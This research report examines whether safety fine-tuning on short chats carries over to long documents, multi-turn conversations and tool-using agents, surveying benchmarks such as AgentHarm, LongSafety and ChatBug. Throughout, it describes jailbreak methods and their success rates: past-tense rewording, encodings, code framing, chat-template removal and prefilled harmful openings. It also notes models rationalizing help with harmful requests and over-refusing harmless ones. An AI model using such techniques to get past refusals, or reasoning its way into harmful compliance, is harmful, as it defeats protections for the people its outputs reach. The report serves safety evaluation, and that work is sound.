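# Does Safety Training on Short Conversations Carry Over to Long, Multi-Turn and Tool-Using Contexts?

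## Safety training data and the contexts deployed models receive

Safety fine-tuning teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and behave honestly. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns from raw text, and developers do it by giving the model good answers to imitate or by rewarding the answers they prefer. Most public data for this purpose consists of short chats in which someone asks a question, perhaps follows up once or twice, and the model replies. Deployed models often work under quite different conditions. A programmer may leave a model running for an hour with access to a file system, and a lawyer may paste in a long contract before asking anything. The evidence is mixed on whether a model that learned to refuse harmful requests in short chats also refuses them in the middle of such work.

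The *context* is everything the model reads before it answers, including the developer's instructions, earlier messages, documents and tool output. The *context format* is the context's length, structure and kinds of content, as distinct from the request itself. This report gives lengths in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. An English word averages a little more than one token.

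### From pretraining to a chat model

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on an older but unusually well-documented family of models, describes training first on sequences of 4,096 tokens and then on sequences of 8,192. Near the end of pretraining, Meta lengthened the sequences in six stages until the largest model could handle 128,000 tokens. These six stages used about 800 billion tokens. The models could therefore read long inputs before they had any safety training. However, a pretrained model continues text, so it may well respond to a question by writing more questions.

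Supervised fine-tuning turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Each example pairs a context *x* with a good reply *y*, and training raises the log probability of the reply given the context, which is the sum over *t* of log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)). Meta, following common practice, computed the training loss only on the reply's tokens, so the model learns to predict the reply from the context but not the context itself. The examples directly teach the model how to reply in the contexts they contain, and its replies in other contexts depend on how that learning generalizes.

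Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually follows. Annotators compare two replies to the same context, and a second network, the reward model *r*, learns to score the preferred one higher, typically by minimizing −log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected)), where x is the context and σ is the logistic function. The chat model is then trained to write replies that score well, with a penalty for diverging too far from the original model. Meta used a simpler, related method, direct preference optimization, which trains the chat model directly on the comparisons without a reinforcement learning loop. Both methods take their contexts from a collected dataset.

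The model receives a conversation as one long string of tokens. The *chat template* is the set of special tokens that mark which parts come from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool. Llama 3's template has header tokens that give each message's source and destination, and termination tokens that mark its end. The system prompt comes first and holds the developer's standing instructions. Tool definitions, usually placed near it, describe functions the model may use, such as one that sends an email and takes an address, a subject and a body. To use a function, the model writes a *tool call*, which is structured output that the surrounding software carries out. The software then appends the result to the context and runs the model again. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that each request resends the whole history because the model keeps no state between runs. A model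 that pursues a task over several such steps is an *agent*.

### What the training examples look like

Two of the best-known public safety datasets are HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons between replies, and BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers with safety labels. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) class both as short-context data in *LongSafety*. They knew of no long-context equivalent, so they built their own training set, which averages 40,900 tokens per example.

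General instruction data from the same years indicates roughly how long training conversations were. Alpaca, an early and much-copied set, has 52,002 single exchanges, with user messages averaging 20 tokens and replies averaging 65, according to *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that conversations in two larger sets average 1,568 tokens for ShareGPT and 1,437 for UltraChat-200k.

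The Llama 3 report breaks down a professional mix for supervised fine-tuning:

| Type of data | Share of examples | Average turns | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 52.66% | 6.3 | 974 |
| Code | 14.89% | 2.7 | 753 |
| Multilingual | 3.01% | 2.7 | 521 |
| Exam-like | 8.14% | 2.3 | 298 |
| Reasoning and tools | 21.19% | 3.1 | 662 |
| Long context | 0.11% | 6.7 | 38,136 |
| All | 100% | 4.7 | 846 |

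About one in 900 examples in Llama 3's fine-tuning data is long, though these examples supply roughly 5% of the tokens. Meta added them after finding that fine-tuning on short data alone caused large losses in the long-context ability gained in pretraining. It was impractical for human annotators to write such examples, so earlier versions of Llama 3 generated most of them. The tasks were question answering, summarization, and reasoning over code repositories, and did not include refusing. The preference data was also short, averaging 1,042 tokens and 3.8 turns, and Meta saw no harm to long-context performance from keeping it short.

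These figures describe what Meta calls its "helpfulness" mix, so they show what ordinary fine-tuning looked like and don't directly describe Meta's safety examples. A very small amount of long examples was enough to carry capabilities over to long contexts, which gives some hope that it might be enough for other behaviors too. Refusal could be different, and the habit of training on chat has lasted. Anthropic found that the alignment data for its Claude 4 models was nearly all chat.

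### What deployed models read

Ordinary chats are still short. Yan and colleagues gathered 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly from ChatGPT, Claude and three other services. The median conversation had two turns and the mean was 4.62, counting each user message and its reply as one turn. The mean is higher because a minority of conversations are very long. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) analyzes part of this data, in which the ChatGPT conversations have a median of three exchanges and a mean of 7.5.

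People may share their longer or odder conversations more readily, which would inflate these numbers. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) instead uses the chat histories of 2,626 volunteers, which contain more than 1.1 million prompts in about 395,000 conversations, or just under three prompts per conversation. That average understates the length of the context a chatbot receives, because the paper counts each change of topic as a new conversation, while a chatbot normally still reads the earlier topics.

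*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied request records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models from different companies. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to more than 6,000 in late 2025, while the average reply grew from about 150 to 400. Programming drove most of the growth. Programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens, and their share of all tokens rose from about 11% in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year.

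The number of requests that arrive with tools attached is harder to establish. Aubakirova and colleagues chart a rising share of tokens from requests that ended in a tool call, but they leave out the larger group of requests that merely offered a tool, which OpenRouter began to record only in September 2025. Anthropic's publications also suggest that tool use is growing, but they don't give the number of requests with tools attached. In its March 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) describes coding work moving from its chat product to its programming interface, where its coding agent, Claude Code, accounts for a large share of sampled traffic. A separate Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions found that people who use Claude Code average 20 hours a week with it. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls* reports that software engineering makes up about half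 of the tool calls on Anthropic's public interface, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each make up a few percent.

Agents' contexts are much longer. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged 4,265 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex by 43 developers. At the median step, the model read about 119,000 tokens of history plus 875 new ones, and wrote 214. The median session had 25 tool calls, and one session in a hundred had more than 1,400. At least half of the sessions contained only one user request, so nearly everything the model read after that request came from tools or its own earlier output. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern at far larger scale in two clusters that serve a commercial coding agent on Alibaba's platform, where most requests came from the software rather than from people.

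Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, measured what filled the context in one production session. At the first step, the system prompt, including the tool descriptions, made up 99.7% of the input. By the last step, number 261, the history of reasoning, tool calls and results had grown to 84.3% of the input, and the model processed 166,721 tokens to produce 151. The user's words were a small share throughout. They may not stay intact either, because when the context nears the length limit, agent software asks the model to replace it with a summary. Zhu and colleagues found this *compaction* in 9.7% of their sessions, and in the production traces of Chang and colleagues, 99% of compactions removed more than 70% of the text.

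The median step in the TraceLab sessions involves about 140 times as many tokens as the average Llama 3 fine-tuning example. This ratio is only a rough guide, because it compares 2024 training data with 2026 use, the TraceLab developers are researchers recording their own coding, and companies may have lengthened their safety data since 2024. Most chats still look much like the training examples, and the mismatch is concentrated in documents, long conversations and agent work.

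### One request in four forms

A single example will help to keep these features apart. Suppose that a user wants a letter that appears to come from a bank and tells a 79-year-old pensioner to move her savings into a new "secure" account, which the user controls. The request is plain fraud, and a model with safety fine-tuning should refuse it. It can reach the model in four forms:

- **Short chat.** The request is the first and only message.
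- **Long document.** The same words follow a 40,000-token document, say the bank's full terms and conditions.
- **Turn 30.** The same words arrive after 29 harmless exchanges about business correspondence.
- **Email tool.** The same words arrive in a short chat, but the context also defines a function that sends email.

The second and third forms are rare in everyday chat, though 40,000 tokens is modest for an agent. The fourth has two versions that are easy to confuse. In one, the user still asks only for the text of the letter, and the tool is available but unused. In the other, the user also asks the model to send the letter. This changes both the format and what the model would be doing, so either change could explain a lower refusal rate.

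### The refusal gap and harmless twins

Putting the same request to a model in two formats gives a *matched pair*, and any systematic difference in behavior then traces back to the format. Over a set of harmful requests, the *refusal gap* for a format *f* is

P(refuse | short chat) − P(refuse | f).

If a model refuses 90% of such requests in short chats and 60% after a long document, the gap for long documents is 30 percentage points. A gap of zero means refusal carried over fully, and a negative gap means the model refuses more in the new format.

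Matching the requests across contexts matters because models refuse some requests much more readily than others. If a model refuses 90% of requests in a chat benchmark and 50% in a benchmark of agent tasks, the gap may be due only to differences between the requests.

However, the refusal gap doesn't show whether a model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A model could refuse 90% of harmful requests in both formats but also refuse 85% of harmless ones when a long document comes first. Its refusal gap would be zero, even though it would barely distinguish fraud from ordinary correspondence after a long document. Each harmful request therefore needs a *harmless twin*, close in topic and wording and in the same format. For the bank letter, the twin could be a real branch manager's letter telling the same pensioner that the bank will never ask her to move her savings. Refusing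 the twin is *over-refusal*. Evaluations should test whether the difference between the two refusal rates persists as the format changes.

Twins also help distinguish caution from confusion when a model fails to comply. After 40,000 tokens, a model may lose track of the request and summarize the document instead, or refuse because it has misread what the user wants. A careless grader would count either reply as safe. If the model also has trouble with the harmless twin, its apparent caution on the harmful request is probably due in part to incompetence. Huang and colleagues address the same problem in their long-context test by having the model choose among four options, which represent misunderstanding the task, failing to find the relevant information, recognizing the danger but responding unsafely, and responding safely.

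### AgentHarm

Many experiments on tool-using models build on *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 110 handwritten, explicitly malicious tasks, ten in each of 11 categories that include fraud, cybercrime, harassment and drugs. Each task has four variants (detailed or open-ended, with or without a hint about which tool to call first), for 440 in total. In a typical fraud task, the user asks the agent to find a forger on the dark web and order a passport by email. A task requires two to eight different tools, and the agent generally has to call them in the right order and use information from one call in the next.

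AgentHarm's tools are simulated. A search function returns a canned list of sites, and an email function reports success without sending anything. This makes the benchmark safe and cheap to run, but somewhat less realistic. The user sends only the opening message, so AgentHarm does not test how a model responds when a user insists in later messages.

Each run produces two measures. The *harm score* is the share of a hand-written checklist that the agent completes. The checklist covers whether the agent called the required functions, in the right order, with the right address. Another model checks only narrow points, such as whether the email is a request for a passport. The *refusal rate* comes from a separate model that classifies whether the agent's messages, taken together, are only a refusal. It is instructed not to count replies that blame missing information or technical trouble. Every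 task also has a harmless version. For example, the fake passport order becomes an email to a consular office about a lost passport.

The original results show why both scores are necessary. GPT-4o refused 48.9% of the harmful tasks and had a harm score of 48.4%. It scored 90.1% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse and 89.9% on their harmless counterparts, so its overall harm score was lower almost entirely because of refusals. Llama 3.1 8B refused 93.9% of the harmful tasks and had a harm score of 3.1%. But it scored only 42.7% on the harmless tasks it accepted, so it would have had limited success on the harmful ones even if it had refused none. Mistral Large 2 refused only 1.1% of the harmful tasks and had a harm score of 82.2%.

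Andriushchenko and colleagues also rewrote part of the benchmark as chat requests that need no tools, which gives a first, rough refusal gap:

| Model | Refusals, chat | Refusals, agent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 50.0% | 22.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.6% | 81.8% | 6.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.2% | 86.4% | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.5% | 88.6% | 6.9 |

All four models refused more requests in chat than as agents, but the evidence is weak for the three Claude models. Although the paper reports a sample of 76 tasks, every percentage is a multiple of 1/44, so the sample was probably 44 tasks, and a gap of 6.8 points would be three requests. When the researchers added a jailbreak template, a block of text designed to stop a model from refusing, Claude 3 Haiku's gap reversed, and it refused 90.9% of the agent tasks and 72.7% of the chat tasks.

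The chat requests and agent tasks are also similar but not true matched pairs, since the chat requests ask for text and the agent tasks ask for actions. The system prompt for the agent runs tells the model to call all necessary tools and ask no follow-up questions, which could by itself make some models more likely to comply. GPT-4o's gap of 22.7 points is large enough to suggest that some safety behavior was lost between chat and agent work, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the tools from the effects of the wording and instructions.

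## How refusals come to depend on the form of a request

Wording is one possible cause of GPT-4o's refusal gap, even though rephrasing a request barely changes how dangerous it is. Models that almost always refused harmful requests have often complied when the tense was changed or a few formatting tokens were left out, in chats no longer than the training examples.

### Many rules fit the same examples

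Suppose a safety dataset contains 2,000 harmful requests, each a short English instruction in the present tense followed by a refusal. A model could fit these examples by learning to refuse requests that would help someone do harm, as the developer intends. It could also fit them by refusing any message that contains a word like "bomb" or "poison", or any short command on a criminal subject. If these rules all predict the refusals equally well, they have the same training loss, so the data don't determine which one the model learns. That depends on the model's pretraining and on which features are easiest to use, and the result is probably some mixture of the rules.

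Harmless examples in the training data can keep a model from learning some of the wrong rules about when to refuse. For example, a helpful answer to "How can I kill weeds?" discourages it from refusing every request that contains "kill". In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, mostly refusals, to 20,000 general instructions. With 2,000, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions, such as where to shoot a photo, that superficially resembled harmful ones. The researchers suspected that the training data had too few questions like these.

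Newer models still react to individual words. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Adding one alarming but irrelevant word to the end of a harmful request raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. This result is a little ambiguous, because in a related test on harmless prompts, nearly all the refusals treated the added word as part of the request. A second experiment avoided this problem by taking harmless requests that a model had wrongly refused and replacing one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points.

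Refusals also depend on sentence form. In *Mood Matters* (2026), harmful requests were refused every time when phrased as commands and 98% of the time when phrased as statements, the highest rates of any form. These two forms also had the highest over-refusal rates, at 25% and 30%. However, refusals did not depend on sentence form alone. When the researchers suppressed an internal feature linked to sentence form, they obtained harmful answers in only 8% of cases.

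### Mismatched generalization

The usual name for the general problem, *mismatched generalization*, comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). It occurs when a model's capabilities extend to a kind of input but its safety training does not. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can understand and carry out requests in forms it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues distinguished this from *competing objectives*, where the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse, as when a user tells the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase.

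Their clearest example used a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had evidently learned to read it during pretraining, and both gave harmful answers to encoded requests. A model that couldn't read the encoding would have been safe from this attack. Greater capability can therefore make the problem worse, because a more capable model understands more forms of request, and developers have to extend safety training to cover them.

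*CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of form in finer steps, rewriting 520 harmful requests as code-completion tasks in three versions, each less like prose than the last. Across eight models of the time, the average share of harmful answers rose from 51% to 68% to 78%. For one version of GPT-4, it rose from 12% to 81%. For Llama-2 7B, it fell from 88% to 54% at the last step, apparently because the model could no longer identify the task. The code also specified a structure for the answer, so the unfamiliar input may not explain the whole effect.

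These models are old, so their exact rates are a poor guide to current ones. In *Probing AI Safety with Source Code*, Narayan, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea with much simpler code, using a one-line function call to represent the request. They still found that 2025 models fell well short on safety.

### Questions, instructions and tense

Bianchi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the form of requests in safety data matters. They took harmful questions such as "How do I break into a house?" and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite them as instructions to produce a guide. They trained one version of LLaMA 7B on the questions, one on the instructions and one on an equal mix, all with examples of at most 512 tokens. The version trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than the other two, but it was still fairly safe, so refusal partly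 carried over. Using instructions for half the data removed most of the difference.

Models can also respond more safely when asked for an opinion than when asked to carry out a task. Even without safety data, LLaMA gave safe answers when Bianchi and colleagues asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it would write an argument for the same claim on request. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) found a similar pattern in eight newer models. Refusal rose from 52% to 88% when a request to do something improper was changed into a question about whether it was acceptable. This change affects the content of the request as well as its form, though, since a researcher who asks whether it is acceptable to drop inconvenient data points hasn't asked the model to drop them.

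The same difficulty affects the best-known study of wording. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 attempts per request. They counted a request as successful if any attempt produced an unsafe answer. As judged by GPT-4, the success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%, and a single attempt worked 57% of the time. Under a stricter judge, the 88% fell to 65%. The success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 0% to 53%.

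Besides changing the tense, the rewriting turned commands into questions, and a question about what people once did is partly a question about history. The researchers also tried questions about the future, which serve as a rough control and succeeded on 61% of requests with GPT-4o but only 5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's failures to refuse therefore seem to have depended specifically on the past tense, while many of GPT-4o's may have come from the switch to questions or from having 20 attempts.

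Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on requests it had not seen:

| Refusals in the training mix | Success of past-tense requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples in the missing form closed the gap, so the model could already recognize these requests as harmful or could learn to do so very quickly. But this fix had a major drawback. The added conversations were general, and I expect that harmless questions about history, paired with helpful answers, would reduce the drawback.

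*PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports that recent image generators are also vulnerable to past-tense requests, although the paper's success rates are inconsistent with each other.

### The chat template

A user's words can also stay exactly the same while the tokens around them change. In safety fine-tuning, nearly every request arrives inside the model's chat template, and the refusal begins right after the header that opens the assistant's turn. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, sent 520 harmful requests with the template's tokens removed, or with another model's template in their place. The table gives the share of answers that a separate safety model judged harmful:

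| Model | Own template | No template | Vicuna's template | ChatML template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 4.6% | 9.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | (own) | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | 77.7% | not tested |

Llama-3's refusals seem to have depended on some sign that it was in a conversation, but almost any sign was enough. Without one, it may have gone back to continuing text, as in pretraining. Mistral was even safer with another model's template than with its own. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 fit the idea of a refusal rule tied to one specific format much better, since they were about as unsafe with another chat template as with none.

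*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the assistant header partway through answers and examined the model's internal activations. Harmful and harmless content were much easier to tell apart at the header tokens than at the last token of the answer itself. One possible mechanism is that models assess harm mainly at the header and may do so poorly when it is missing.

People who use an ordinary chat product can't remove the template, which limits the practical danger, but anyone who runs an open model or uses an interface that accepts raw text can. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which tested 32 open and eight commercial models, lists text-completion interfaces among the main risks.

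Template dependence has also complicated attempts to repair models that lost their refusals through later fine-tuning. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) found that after several existing repair methods, 40–70% of attacks still succeeded in a raw format that the repair had not covered, though the paper's own method reduced the rate to single digits. Damage seems to carry over to other formats more easily than repairs do. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training a small model on a larger model's chat answers made it less safe both with and without the chat template.

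Bad behavior can also depend on format. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. These models misbehaved more when the researchers formatted unrelated questions to resemble the training code.

### The first few tokens of an answer

Safety training can be narrow in its effect on the output as well as in the inputs it covers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with the pretrained models they came from. For a harmful request *x* and a harmful answer *y*, they measured at each position *k* the divergence

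D_KL( π_chat(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) ),

which is large when the two models give very different probabilities for the next token. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Safety training had mostly changed how an answer begins.

A model without safety training can look safe if its answers start with a refusal. Without safety training, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%, because text that begins this way rarely goes on to give instructions. When they started safety-trained models' answers with the first several tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

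Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data and the reward. People who write example answers don't begin to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so it gets almost no practice at stopping one. Training on examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals extended the effect of safety training further into the answer and often made attacks less successful. Changing the order of the training data can also help. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged order suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly as standard preference training, including far into the answer.

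An agent's output often begins with a tool call. When a user asks for the fraudulent bank letter in a short chat, the first token mostly decides whether the model refuses or starts the letter. If the user also asks the model to send the letter and it has an email tool, it can begin with a tool call instead. Safety data made only of chats contain no examples where the model could have called a tool but should have refused. Once the call has begun, the next tokens are the function's name, the address and the text of the email. "I apologize" doesn't fit naturally among them, and training that mainly affects the opening of a response would do little to prevent the rest of the email call.

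This is a prediction from the text results, since Qi and colleagues did not test tool calls. I don't expect it to hold for every model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the agent tasks in AgentHarm, and many newer models write some reasoning before they call a tool, so their output again starts with ordinary sentences. Each step also begins with a new assistant header, so a long task gives the model many chances to refuse.

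### Harmless training data with written reasoning

The format of training data that has nothing to do with safety can also affect refusal. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned pretrained models on 20,480 math problems in two versions. Both had the same problems and the same final solutions, but one also included the long reasoning that led to them, with its false starts and checks. They then tested the models on harmful requests. For Qwen3-14B, the results were:

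| Training | Harmful answers | Answers that rationalize helping |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Math without reasoning | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| Math with reasoning | 53.7% | 67.3% |

Two other models showed the same pattern. The last column counts answers in which the model rationalized helping, for example by deciding that the request must be for educational purposes. Ren and colleagues suggest that models learn persistence from long reasoning and then treat their own reluctance as another obstacle to overcome. Across training checkpoints, harmful answers and rationalizing rose and fell together in the models trained with reasoning (a correlation of 0.98), but not in those trained without it.

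The matched problems and solutions make this a good experiment, but the reasoning version is far longer, so its models also trained on many more tokens, which may account for some of the damage. More importantly, the starting models had not been through safety fine-tuning. Their refusals came from pretraining and may have been easier to remove than those of a finished chat model.

Training a model to reason at length can make it less safe if the training covers only math and includes no examples of reasoning that ends in a refusal. Reasoning does not make models unsafe in general, since the three safest open models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* were all reasoning models.

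### Where refusal carries over

If refusals were tied to every detail of the training examples, translation should break them completely, since it changes nearly every token. Often it doesn't. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, expanded 200 harmful English requests into 60 languages, with two paraphrases of each and varied details. They also made harmless twins by filling the same sentences with innocent details. The table shows their results for five of the models:

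| Model | Unsafe answers, original English | Unsafe answers, translated | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Qwen did best, refusing harmful requests in all these forms while still answering nearly all the harmless twins. GPT-OSS was equally safe but refused almost a third of the twins. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since human reviewers agreed only 65% of the time that a supposedly harmless prompt was harmless. Olmo's perfect score in English was a very poor guide to its safety elsewhere.

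Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest why models are more likely to keep refusing a request when it is translated than when its tense is changed. Models seem to represent a sentence in similar ways whatever its language, so a refusal learned in English applies almost automatically to the translation, whereas the past and present tenses need distinct representations. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing works across languages, which supports the first part of the explanation, but the part about tense remains a guess.

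Another possible explanation for Qwen's score is that its developers trained it on harmful requests in many languages, in which case most of the 60 would not have been new to it. Neuwinger and colleagues can't separate the two explanations, because they measured finished models and not what each model learned from English alone.

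## Requests surrounded by long documents

Adding a long document to a request changes several things at once. Suppose the request for the fraudulent bank letter follows 40,000 tokens of the bank's terms and conditions. The input is far longer than most safety training examples, and the harmful words make up well under 1% of it. If the user puts the request before the document, 40,000 tokens separate it from the reply. The request may also be spread through the text, so that the model has to work out what the user wants from scattered details. Many experiments change several of these factors together, and they often use documents on the same subject as the request, which matters a good deal.

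### A large drop, partly built into the score

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,543 cases, separate from Huang and colleagues' training set of the same name. Crowd workers collected web documents on sensitive subjects and wrote three harmful instructions for each, and the researchers kept the one most likely to cause safety problems. The documents average 5,424 words. One describes how suburban and urban drug dealers handle conflict, and its instruction asks for three methods of drug dealing. The researchers gave 16 models each instruction with and without its document. GPT-4o mini judged the answers using a three-part procedure that was 92% accurate on a hand-labeled test set.

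Every model scored lower on safety with the document. Llama-3.1-8B dropped the most, from 74.2% safe to 13.4%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped the least, from 89.9% to 77.7%.

However, the two scores use different standards. Each model answered the long version twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after, and a case counted as safe only if both answers were safe. The instruction alone required only one safe answer. If each answer is independently safe 75% of the time, both will be safe only 56% of the time (0.75² ≈ 0.56), so a model's score could drop 19 points without the model becoming any less safe.

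The published scores allow a rough correction. If the two answers were independent and equally likely to be safe, the rate for a single answer would be the square root of the long score:

| Model | Instruction alone | With document, both answers safe | With document, one answer (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 87.6% |
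| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 51.6% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 43.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 36.6% |

With this correction, Claude 3.5 Haiku's loss shrinks from 12 points to about 2, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 61 to about 38. The real losses are probably somewhat larger, because some requests are easier to refuse than others, so a model's two answers to the same request will tend to agree. The scoring can't explain all of Llama's loss, because even if its two answers had disagreed as often as possible given its scores, single answers would have been safe at most 57% of the time.

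A smaller problem is that some instructions refer directly to the document. About a quarter of all the instructions ask the model to summarize or rewrite something, and one asks it to rewrite an article so that it claims all wars are just. Without the article, a model may ask for the missing text, and the judge would probably count that reply as safe. That instruction is also only mildly harmful, if at all.

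The models could recognize most of these requests as harmful when prompted to. A system prompt designed to make models put safety ahead of helpfulness raised the score with long documents from 13.4% to 84.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.4% to 95.2% for GPT-4o. The benchmark has no matching harmless requests, so some of this gain may come from a tendency to refuse harmless requests too.

### Absolute length

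*Length generalization* means keeping a learned behavior on inputs longer than those seen in training. One obstacle is how models represent position. A model uses *attention* to draw information from earlier tokens, but attention doesn't account for token order unless the developer adds position information. Many models use *rotary position encoding*, which rotates each token's internal vectors by angles proportional to its position. The strength of attention between tokens at positions *m* and *n* then depends on their content and on the distance *m* − *n*. If the training data never included distances of 100,000 tokens, the model wasn't trained on the rotations they produce, and attention over such distances may be unreliable.

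Developers teach models to use text far back in their input by lengthening the training sequences late in pretraining, as Meta did for Llama 3. This doesn't teach them to refuse harmful requests after reading a lot of text.

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) ran a fairly clean test of length in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They inserted 100 requests from AdvBench, a common set of harmful instructions, word for word into text from unrelated books. Every prompt ended with the same neutral instruction to describe the complete procedure based on the inserted facts. Across 15 models, the average share of safe responses was 100% with no added text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. Most of the drop came from Gemini 3 Flash, which fell to 55%. The other 14 models still averaged 97% at the greatest length.

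These scores somewhat overstate the models' safety, because a response counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the highest of five harm scores. Partly harmful answers and failures to find the request both counted as safe. When the researchers hid harmless requests in the same way, GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, found 95% of them with no added text but only 75% in 64,000 tokens. Even so, most of these models evidently kept refusing plainly stated requests in long inputs.

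Agents had more trouble with length. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to 44 AgentHarm tasks in their easiest form, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to call first. The main experiment put random tokens after the task. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. GPT-5 refused at a steady, high rate up to 150,000 tokens, the longest padding it could handle. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less with moderate padding and more near its length limit.

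Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% of the harmful tasks at first, and less often as the padding grew. The size of the drop is unclear, because the paper's abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, but its results section reports that the rate halved, which would leave it at about 40%.

These changes in refusal don't directly measure changes in safety, because most of the models also became less able to do the tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and the researchers suspect that some of its added refusals had causes other than safety training. Grok refused less, but it could do little damage because its performance collapsed on harmful tasks, as it did on harmless ones, where its score fell to zero. An agent that lost its refusals but kept its abilities would be much more dangerous, but none of the four models clearly did so across the full range of padding lengths.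 DeepSeek came closest, with slightly higher harm scores for padding of up to 50,000 tokens.

Random tokens are also a poor imitation of an agent's history. GPT-4.1-nano did better on the harmful tasks when the padding was coherent text, either fiction or Wikipedia articles related to the task. It did worst when the padding was other task descriptions. The model providers' filters may also have affected the refusal rates.

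### Before or after the document

Lu and colleagues describe cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B complied with an instruction placed before the document but refused the same instruction placed after it. They suggest that the intervening text distracts the model from the harmful instruction. Their main score combines the two positions, so it doesn't show how common this pattern is.

In the padding study, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also lost ability faster when the padding came after the task, separating the instructions from the model's work. Fu and colleagues found little effect from moving the relevant passages around within a long text, but their final instruction always came last, so the model had just read what it was supposed to do.

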